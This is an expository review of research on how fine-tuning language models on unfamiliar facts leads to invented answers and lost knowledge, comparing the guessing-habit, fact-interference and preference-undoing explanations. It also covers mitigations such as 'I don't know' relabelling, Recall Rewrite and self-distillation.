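The overall scores are low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown. But after long training on Unknown facts alone, the model also failed on 44% of the questions it had once answered correctly under every prompt.

The best training set consisted of MaybeKnown facts rather than HighlyKnown ones, which the model knew best. Training on MaybeKnown facts raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on other categories. A developer who kept only HighlyKnown facts would therefore also lose some accuracy.

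#### A straight-line model of the harm

Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fits their results well. Let *N*<sub>kn</sub> and *N*<sub>unk</sub> be the numbers of known and Unknown training questions that the model has learned to answer so far, and |*D*| the size of the training set. Then test accuracy, in percent, is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

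The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and passes through the data. Learning an Unknown answer lowers accuracy about as much as learning a Known one raises it.

In a training set that is half known and half Unknown, a model might early on have learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the Unknown half. These make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, so the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. By the end of training the model has learned everything, so both fractions are 0.5 and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. For this mixture, Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula is a few points too low at both ends, but its fall of 3.4 points is close to the measured fall of 4.2.

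Accuracy also fell on kinds of fact that never appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these, including who founded a company and who wrote a book, after discarding five others that were too similar to the training questions. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on those seven, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of fact in the training set. Fine-tuning on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make a model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues read this as further support for the idea that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

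### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

If the training answers reward guessing, changing those answers while keeping the questions should help. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the half-and-half training set, replacing every Unknown answer with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals, against 43 right and 57 wrong for the model with the original training answers. The change therefore led to 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Longer training also no longer did much damage, as accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%.

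Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) introduced a method of this kind in *R-Tuning*. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the trainer first finds the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes the model on a set in which those questions have answers such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to decline carried over to tasks outside the training data. However, *Utilize the Flow Before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2025) reports that sorting questions only by whether the model's first answer was correct can lead the model to decline many questions it could have answered.

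Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why relabelling works. During fine-tuning, a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, because it has nothing stored to connect with the question. But it can still lower its loss by finding one response pattern that does reasonably well on all of them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

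$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the training answer or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. *P* is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the *P* with the lowest loss is the mix of answers given to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

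They first tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on four-choice exam questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even set moved towards giving each letter equal probability, while the other moved towards an even split between B and C.

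In a second test, Kang and colleagues trained models on trivia questions with three different sets of answers. When all the training answers were correct, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the training answer to unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, the model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A model therefore learns to decline the questions it can't answer only if the "I don't know" examples match gaps in its own knowledge.

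#### Rewards

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave models +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for declining. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than declining if declining scores −3, but worse if it scores 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when declining scored −3 and declined when it scored 0. Reinforcement learning stops a model from guessing only if declining scores higher than a guess does on average, which supports Schulman's worry about crude rewards.

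Reward models have the same fault. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. The reward model came to rate nearly any unfamiliar answer as correct if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and as incorrect if they were all incorrect. A reward model that gives high scores to facts it can't check will make the language model more likely to invent them.

They used this finding to improve longer texts, namely biographies and plot summaries. They trained two reward models to give +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The standard model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, many of which contained true facts that Llama 2 didn't have. The "conservative" model was trained on Llama 2's own answers. Because Llama 2 is usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, the conservative model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores. Reinforcement learning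 with the conservative model produced far fewer false facts than with the standard model, and about as many true ones. It also produced far fewer false facts than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones.

When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early Jim Henson puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small, yellow, furry dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards gave a less detailed but nearly correct answer, calling it a series of short films featuring puppets.

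Kang and colleagues show that the trainer can control how a model responds to questions it can't answer. They don't show that unfamiliar examples increase guessing, because all their training sets contained some. They also define "unfamiliar" broadly. An exam question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, which includes many questions the model would usually get right.

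### Keeping training answers within the model's knowledge

Most real training answers are longer than a name or a letter and contain several facts, some of which the model may know. Replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would discard the facts it knows too. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the problem into account when developing Llama 3 by keeping the instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

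Becker and colleagues call this approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and have tested it claim by claim. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, starts by testing which claims the base model can recall. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, then rewrites each training answer without the claims that failed this test, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, this turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals. The whole process cost $44.

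The claims it removes are often true. One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, Qwen's base model gave the figure as 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer explains what dark matter is and omits the number.

Becker and colleagues compared the method with ordinary SFT on the same questions, using two base models and two tests of 500 prompts each. The tests were their biography test and WildHalu, which covers people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

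| Model and test | Share of claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, WildHalu | 76.6% → 84.2% | 8,059 → 6,157 | 2 → 55 |
| Qwen 3 4B, biographies | 36.0% → 56.2% | 5,061 → 2,561 | 4 → 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu | 77.9% → 82.7% | 7,830 → 6,730 | 6 → 40 |
| OLMo 3 7B, biographies | 37.3% → 47.3% | 5,347 → 3,730 | 3 → 120 |

The gains came with a large loss of coverage. On biographies, Qwen declined half the prompts and gave half as many supported claims. But the figures imply that its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The average score on four general benchmarks barely changed, falling from 69.8 to 68.9.

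More training data would probably not have achieved the same thing. Qwen did no better on biographies after SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, with 34.4% of its claims supported. Training on answers that the base model had written itself didn't help either (34.0%). Those answers can include things the base model invented, and training on inventions rewards guessing just as training on unfamiliar truths does.

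The table compares training sets that differ in several ways, including the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals in every training set. They varied only which claims they kept in the other 1,777 answers. When the model knew all the knowledge-dependent claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported and it declined 214 of the 500 prompts. The figures were 39.5% and 13 refusals when it knew half of them, and 39.1% and 4 refusals when it knew none.

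The difference in refusals is striking because the training sets contained the same number of them. Kang and colleagues' account probably explains it. When the other answers contain only known claims, a refusal is the only response the model sees paired with something it doesn't know. When the other answers include unknown claims, the model also sees confident answers paired with things it doesn't know, and these outnumber the refusals it could imitate.

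However, the results don't show the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. Having half the claims unknown was about as harmful as having all of them unknown. A moderate number of unknown claims may be enough to teach the model to guess. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because answers averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

Goldberg argued that trainers must use reinforcement learning because they can't tell what a model knows. Recall Rewrite shows that they can estimate it well enough to make supervised fine-tuning much safer. He and Schulman may still have been right that later training helps. The official OLMo 3 model declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning and 229 after preference training and reinforcement learning, and its share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. Recall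 Rewrite did worse than this with OLMo on biographies but better on WildHalu.

### Lost facts as evidence of a habit

The guessing view is about invented answers, but the experiment that made it famous measured the loss of known facts. Like Kaplan and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. They note that the model may have forgotten the answer or may still have it stored but fail to give it, and they treat both cases alike.

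A habit of guessing doesn't obviously produce such errors. A student who guesses on unfamiliar exam questions still gets the familiar ones right. The guessing view can explain why accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% only if the model learned to produce plausible answers without drawing on what it had stored. That is possible, but damage to the stored facts would be a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, now reinterpret the effect as factual forgetting.

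The timing of the harm also fits forgetting better than learning to guess. Goldberg expected memorising an unknown answer to be harmless and generalising from it to be harmful. Since models tend to learn the general form of a task first, a habit of answering whether or not they know the answer should appear early. In the 2024 experiment, the measured harm came late and grew as the model memorised the new facts. The habit might still have formed early, but the experiment could not detect a shift from declining to guessing because the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question at both stages.

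The best evidence in that experiment for a habit of guessing is the damage to unrelated kinds of fact, but it is at most suggestive. New facts about places could disturb stored facts about founders if the model represents the names in both kinds of fact in similar ways. Researchers tested this possibility in 2026 by comparing name-like identifiers with random ones. The success of "I don't know" labels doesn't show whether the model learned to guess either, because the labels remove both the reward for guessing and the new facts that might have overwritten old ones.

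The model's own judgement of whether it knows an answer would be more direct evidence. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training on new facts does not align this judgement with what the model now knows, and can severely disrupt it. The paper proposes keeping the new facts but changing the text around them. The model writes its own response, the trainer replaces only the incorrect answer, and the loss applies only to the answer. Recall Rewrite instead aims to remove the unknown facts themselves.

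Questions about things that don't exist provide a cleaner test, because a model can't forget a fact that was never true. Becker and colleagues mixed questions about invented concepts with an equal number of answerable ones. Qwen declined 43.9% of the invented-concept questions after ordinary SFT and 66.3% after Recall Rewrite. Some of this increase came from general caution, since the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. But in the controlled test, the models trained on data in which half or none of the claims were known declined invented concepts only about as often as the ordinary model did, and a smaller share of their refusals were justified. They had seen as many examples of declining as the model trained only on known claims. A learned habit of guessing can explain that difference more easily than forgetting can.

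## The view that new facts disturb old ones

A neural network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have developed many ways to limit it. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it also explains why models give more wrong answers after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, because storing the new facts alters what the model had stored about similar things. If they are right, the harm should depend on how many new facts the model actually learns and how closely these resemble the old ones.

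### What happens to the old facts

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and four kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the language of a written work. Accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question-and-answer format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. Without the unknown facts in the training set, held-out accuracy finished at 96%.

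Fine-tuning itself was therefore not the problem. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, finishing at 85% to 86% with the unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, from about 64% to 43% on facts that the 1.5B model had got right under some prompts but not others. On facts it could barely produce, ordinary SFT hardly changed accuracy, which went from about 15% to 14%, but training on known facts alone lowered it to 4–5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on well-known facts makes it harder for a model to recall the facts it knows least well. Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training set therefore protects most of what a model knows, but not its weakest knowledge.

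### Two ways to protect them

Language models like Qwen alternate between two types of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from a name in the question to the point where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers then process each token's activation separately, and earlier research traced much of a model's factual knowledge to them. Kaplan and colleagues trained each type while freezing the other:

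| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. The number of new facts learned seems to matter more than which layers change. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% of the new facts and scored 92% on the held-out facts. When they trained another part, it learned 24% and scored 88%.

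These results count against the idea that rewarding confident answers is enough to damage old knowledge. The attention-only model was trained on the same unknown questions and confident answers, but it kept its old facts. It may still have become more likely to invent answers, which this test can't detect.

Freezing layers is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For this purpose, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. The copy, called the teacher, is the model after one pass over the known facts, so it has learned the format but none of the new material. For each token, the loss is

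$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_v p_\tau(v)\,\log\frac{p_\tau(v)}{q_\tau(v)}$$

where *v* runs over all possible next tokens, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities from the teacher and from the model in training. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The setting λ, here 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ, here 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

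With this penalty, the model learned 93% of the new facts and scored 91% on the held-out ones, about 2 points below its peak. The penalty uses only the fine-tuning examples, so a developer doesn't need the model's original training data. Methods that limit changes to the weights, such as LoRA, did only slightly better than ordinary SFT.

The protection appears to come from preserving the teacher's ranking of plausible answers. In a later test with 10,000 new facts, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens cut the loss of old facts from about 10 points to 3, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

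Self-distillation probably also leaves the model less confident in newly learned answers than ordinary SFT does. The two parts of the loss conflict over a new answer, because the teacher gave that answer little probability. For a one-token answer and these settings, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the new answer a probability of roughly 50% to 65%, whereas ordinary SFT pushes the probability towards 100%. The lower probability is still enough to make the new answer the model's most likely one, and so to pass an accuracy test.

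#### A test on ordinary instruction data

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses. They had another model find the examples that contained facts and write short questions about them, then held out 229 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably knew. They also had a model judge the quality of its responses to 200 instructions:

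| Training | Held-out known facts after five passes | Change from the untuned model | Responses preferred to the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Ordinary SFT finished 7.4 points below its peak, the figure Kaplan and colleagues emphasise, but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the untuned model. It reached its peak of 86.9% after three passes, so on data like this, stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

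### Which new facts do the damage

Kaplan and colleagues then tested three explanations for why learning new facts harms old ones. The model might be learning to answer regardless of what it knows, it might be running out of capacity, or the new facts might be interfering with similar old ones.

The 1.5B model was trained on the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the facts in every case.

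With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than about 4 points, however many identifiers there were. If the model had run out of capacity, it should have lost old facts in both cases. When Kaplan and colleagues paired the million places with invented country names or random labels, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers.

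They also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's activations for each set were to its activations for real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set:

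| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a set of names resembled real cities to the untuned model, the more harm it did.

The activations for held-out places also shifted during training, by about 5% in the first pass, whichever names the model was learning. The shift then stayed near 5% when the model was learning random identifiers but grew to about 11% when it was learning name-like places. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5% even for name-like places.

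#### Could a guessing habit explain the same result?

The experiment is good evidence against a shortage of room, but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. A random identifier looks nothing like a place name, so the model may treat questions about identifiers separately. It could learn to guess a country whenever it sees a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still answer questions about Milan from memory. Kang and colleagues' finding that models learn a particular response to unfamiliar questions makes this plausible. The intermediate sets don't rule it out, because a guessing habit might carry over more easily between names that look alike.

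The effect of scale is harder to explain as guessing. A thousand examples should be enough to teach a model the habit of naming a country, yet the loss from name-like places kept growing up to a million. If guessing were the cause, the habit would have to keep getting stronger long after the model had learned to answer every question. That is possible, since more facts also meant more training, but interference explains the growth more directly.

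### How overlap could cause forgetting

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a table that returns an answer when given a name. The model represents each place *x* by a list of numbers *k<sub>x</sub>*, called its key, and each possible answer *y* by another list, *u<sub>y</sub>*. The memory *W* is a sum with one term for each stored fact, and it gives every answer a score:

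$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for *x*, and the model gives whichever answer has the highest score. Now suppose the model takes one training step on a new place *j* with the answer *a*. For an old place *h*, the score of each answer *y* changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

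where η is the step size and ū is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for the new place. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The first bracket is how strongly the step pushes answer *y* up or down. The second is the overlap between the new key and the old one, which determines how much of that push reaches the old fact.

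A small example shows how this can erase a fact. Suppose the memory contains only one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and the only possible answers are Italy, whose list is (1, 0), and Greece, whose list is (0, 1). Let Milan's key be (1, 0) and Bergadena's be (0.8, 0.6).

1. The overlap between the keys is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.
2. Before training, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy, only because its key resembles Milan's. Turned into a probability, this makes the model 69% sure that Bergadena is in Italy.
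3. One step of size 1 teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. It lowers Bergadena's score for Italy by 0.69 and raises its score for Greece by 0.69.
4. Milan's scores move by 0.8 times as much, or 0.55. Milan now scores 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the model gives the wrong country.

For a random identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.1, the same step changes Milan's scores by about 0.05. Italy still has the higher score, 0.95 to 0.05.

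In this example, the model's confidence that Milan is in Greece is only 53%, whereas its confidence in Italy was 73%. Interference can therefore produce a wrong answer without making the model confident in it, at least at first. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether models are confident in the wrong answers they give after losing facts.

#### What the memory model predicts

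When a model learns many new facts, the pushes on an old fact add up. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting it as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

where *m<sub>h</sub>* is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, *d* is the length of the keys, and *g* is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and with their overlap. It should also be worse for facts the model knew less securely, as the experiments found.

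The formula predicts which conditions will cause more forgetting, but not how much more. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiments reuse the same countries as answers many times. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although the activations that serve as keys changed by up to 11%.

Even the predicted order is wrong in one comparison, if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a total *S<sub>h</sub>* of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. Activations for very different texts are often similar, so the true overlap of the identifiers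 may be much smaller than 0.45. The memory model still helps explain why similar names interfere, but it works best for comparing equal numbers of facts.

### Losing track of the name

A model can also fail to recall an old fact because it makes less use of the name in the question. Each attention layer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on the words "What is the occupation of" leaves less for the person's name.

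Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) that this happens when models train on facts they know poorly. They built two training sets about countries, sports and occupations, in which the answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set covered well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other covered obscure ones. On test questions with other answers, a model trained on the well-known subjects scored 44.5% and one trained on the obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The model trained on obscure subjects also gave less attention to the subject's name.

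The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the one trained on famous subjects did better on questions about more obscure subjects.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a very small model that has a single attention layer. In one training step, its attention weights change in proportion to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\big(\phi(s)\,\phi(p)^\top - \phi(p)\,\phi(p)^\top\big)$$

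where φ(*s*) represents the name and φ(*p*) the wording of the question. The numbers *s*<sub>rel</sub> and *p*<sub>rel</sub> measure how much the name and the wording each help to produce the correct answer. If the person is obscure, the name helps little, while the word "occupation" already makes "actor" a good guess. The first bracket is then negative, and attention moves from the name to the wording. The last term doesn't involve the name at all, so a single step shifts attention for every subject that the model is asked about in the same words. Training on a well-known fact pushes attention back towards the name.

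This mechanism adds an explanation that the guessing view lacked, of how a habit of guessing can override facts that are still in the model's weights. It can do so if the habit is to answer based on the type of question instead of the name in it.

#### Tests on invented people

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the same shift while controlling which facts the model already knew. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught 2,000 of these people to Qwen2.5-1.5B in an extra round of pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about known people, but substituted unknown people in questions about one kind of fact.

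When the unknown facts were birth years, accuracy on the birth years of held-out known people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by at most about 3 points. Larger models also lost accuracy on the kind of fact that contained the unknown people. After only one pass, it fell by 81% of its original value in Qwen3-8B and by 74% in Qwen2.5-32B.

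A few known examples of the same kind gave a good deal of protection. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of one kind of fact, such as birth years, with unknown ones and kept the rest, the harm was mild. Even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage once the remaining known ones of that kind were removed. The share of unfamiliar facts in the whole dataset can therefore be a poor guide to the risk.

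The model's attention to the person's name fell along with its accuracy. To test whether the drop in attention was a cause, Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the attention layers' output, which greatly reduced the drop in accuracy on the affected kind of fact. They also trained a model entirely on unknown facts and then added known facts at the end, making up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. The recovery extended to kinds of fact missing from the final batch, which suggests that some of the old facts had become unreachable rather than erased.

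Dang and colleagues also tested what carries the harm from one question to another. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested variants of each question on known people:

| Test question, compared with the training question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
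| Different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

Training had a much larger effect on the question of whether the year is even, asked in nearly the same words, than on the question of whether it is odd, asked in new words. This gives some support to the objection about random identifiers, because it shows that the effects of training can stay largely within questions that look alike. But Dang and colleagues changed the wording around the name, while Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording and changed the name.

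#### Evidence against an attention shift

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found severe forgetting with almost no change in attention. They trained a tiny 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

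Fine-tuning on people who were already in the model's original training data did not cause this damage. In one run, accuracy on people who had appeared rarely in that data rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues then reproduced the main pattern in an even simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention. They conclude that most of the damage happens in the feed-forward layers, where new associations corrupt existing ones. This fits the memory account well except for the timing, because in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments old facts faded as the model learned new ones, not before.

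The early collapse may occur partly because the model started out overconfident. As soon as it had learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began making confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though less confident than those about familiar people. Fine-tuning on new people first has to undo these predictions, and the changes this requires may also damage the model's knowledge of the old facts.

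The disagreement over attention is partly about whether "change" refers to attention weights or attention patterns. Attention patterns depend on the activations that reach each layer, so they can shift even if only the feed-forward weights change. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that feed-forward training alone causes the full loss is therefore compatible with a drop in attention to names. Ghosal and colleagues' mechanism is harder to reconcile with the attention-only result, because it implies that changes to attention weights should be enough to suppress old facts. But half of the training facts in that experiment were well known, and according to Ghosal and colleagues' theory, those would have pushed attention back towards the names. Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned on the same style of biography that the model had learned from, so there was no new question wording for it to attend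 to.

### Harm to other kinds of fact

The hardest result to explain with the memory account comes from the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by up to 6 points on kinds of fact that never appeared in fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues' held-out facts were of the same kinds as their training facts, and their invented names were all place names, so their experiments don't show whether overlapping keys could explain this drop.

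Ghosal and colleagues' theorem covers only questions with the same wording. Real questions of different kinds share some words, and Dang and colleagues' results suggest that the harm spreads partly through those shared words. In a version of their experiment with real facts, accuracy fell by 37% of its original value for the kind of fact that was unknown, and by 3% for other kinds that the model was still being trained on. It fell by 7% on a broader set of real questions. Training on known facts may limit how far the damage spreads, which would make it more visible on subjects outside the training set.

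### When new facts spread usefully

The evidence for this view so far concerns lost facts. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the spread of new facts can also produce invented answers, and that the same tendency lets models draw sensible conclusions. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris should be able to infer that he probably speaks French. But if the other Parisians in its training data happen to program in Java, it may also infer that Raul does.

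Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. The training data included one fact about every person, such as their city, but a second fact, such as their language, for only 20% of them. A fixed rule determined the second fact from the first. In one dataset the rule matched the real world, so people in Paris spoke French. In the other four it was arbitrary, linking, for example, a country to a programming language or a sport to a type of music.

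Huang and colleagues then asked for the second fact about the other 80% and checked where the answer that fitted the rule ranked among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. When the rule matched the real world, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for all five models. With the arbitrary rules, it was between 0.63 and 1.18 for Llama 3 8B, so the model had usually learned those too. As few as four examples of each pairing were enough. But models didn't always learn the arbitrary rules. When cities were paired with the wrong languages, Qwen2 7B ranked the answer that fitted the rule at 4.55 on average, no better than chance.

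They trace the effect to the way training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well. In a model with one attention layer, they prove that training favours a simple solution that reuses the same structure for everyone who shares a first fact. The correct answer's lead over its rivals is at least 1 for the training examples. For a person whose second fact is missing from the data, the lead of the answer that fits the rule is at least

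$$\min\left(\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right)$$

where *m*<sub>train</sub> and *m*<sub>test</sub> are the numbers of people with and without the second fact in training. With 20% and 80%, this is √0.25, or 0.5. The model therefore prefers an answer that it never saw for that person, and the mathematics makes no distinction between a rule that reflects a real cause and one that is a coincidence.

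Calling the second case a hallucination is a little harsh. Every Parisian in the data whose programming language was known used Java, so Java is a reasonable guess for Raul, and the model's error is stating that guess as a fact. A training method that completely stopped new facts from affecting related ones would probably also stop the model from working out that Raul speaks French.

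## The view that fine-tuning undoes preference training

Developers usually train a chat model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. On this view, preference training instilled that habit and later fine-tuning undoes or bypasses it, so the model goes back to writing plausible answers to unfamiliar questions. This would explain why a fine-tuned model invents answers, but not why it loses facts.

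### Three versions of the proposal

One way fine-tuning could undo preference training is by teaching the model a new kind of answer. For example, a company's SFT data may teach it to give the delivery address in a contract, a kind of answer that no judge compared with an alternative during preference training. The model may keep the habit it learned in preference training, but it hasn't been trained to apply that habit to the new answers.

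Fine-tuning might instead overwrite the weights that made the model decline to answer, much as training on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones. If so, the model should stop abstaining even on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning may also leave the weights behind the habit intact, but the new prompts may not trigger it. Preference training mostly uses ordinary chat requests, so it may not have covered rigid templates or prompts full of another model's activations, like those given to activation oracles.

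| Version | Abstention on ordinary questions after fine-tuning | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| No judge compared the new answers | Remains, unless the new style of answer spreads | Preference training on the new answers |
| Fine-tuning overwrote the weights | Disappears | Protecting or restoring those weights |
| The prompt format is unfamiliar | Remains | Asking in the ordinary chat format |

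### Where "I don't know" comes from

All three versions assume that preference training taught the model to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training. The questions included some with no known answer, some with false premises and some with missing details, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it.

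For most kinds of question, the share that the model correctly declined to answer tended to rise during SFT and again during DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The exception was questions with missing context, which the model became much worse at declining during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions.

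Both SFT and preference training therefore contributed to abstention. How much each contributes probably depends on the training recipe. OLMo 3, for example, rarely declined to write a biography until the training stages after SFT.

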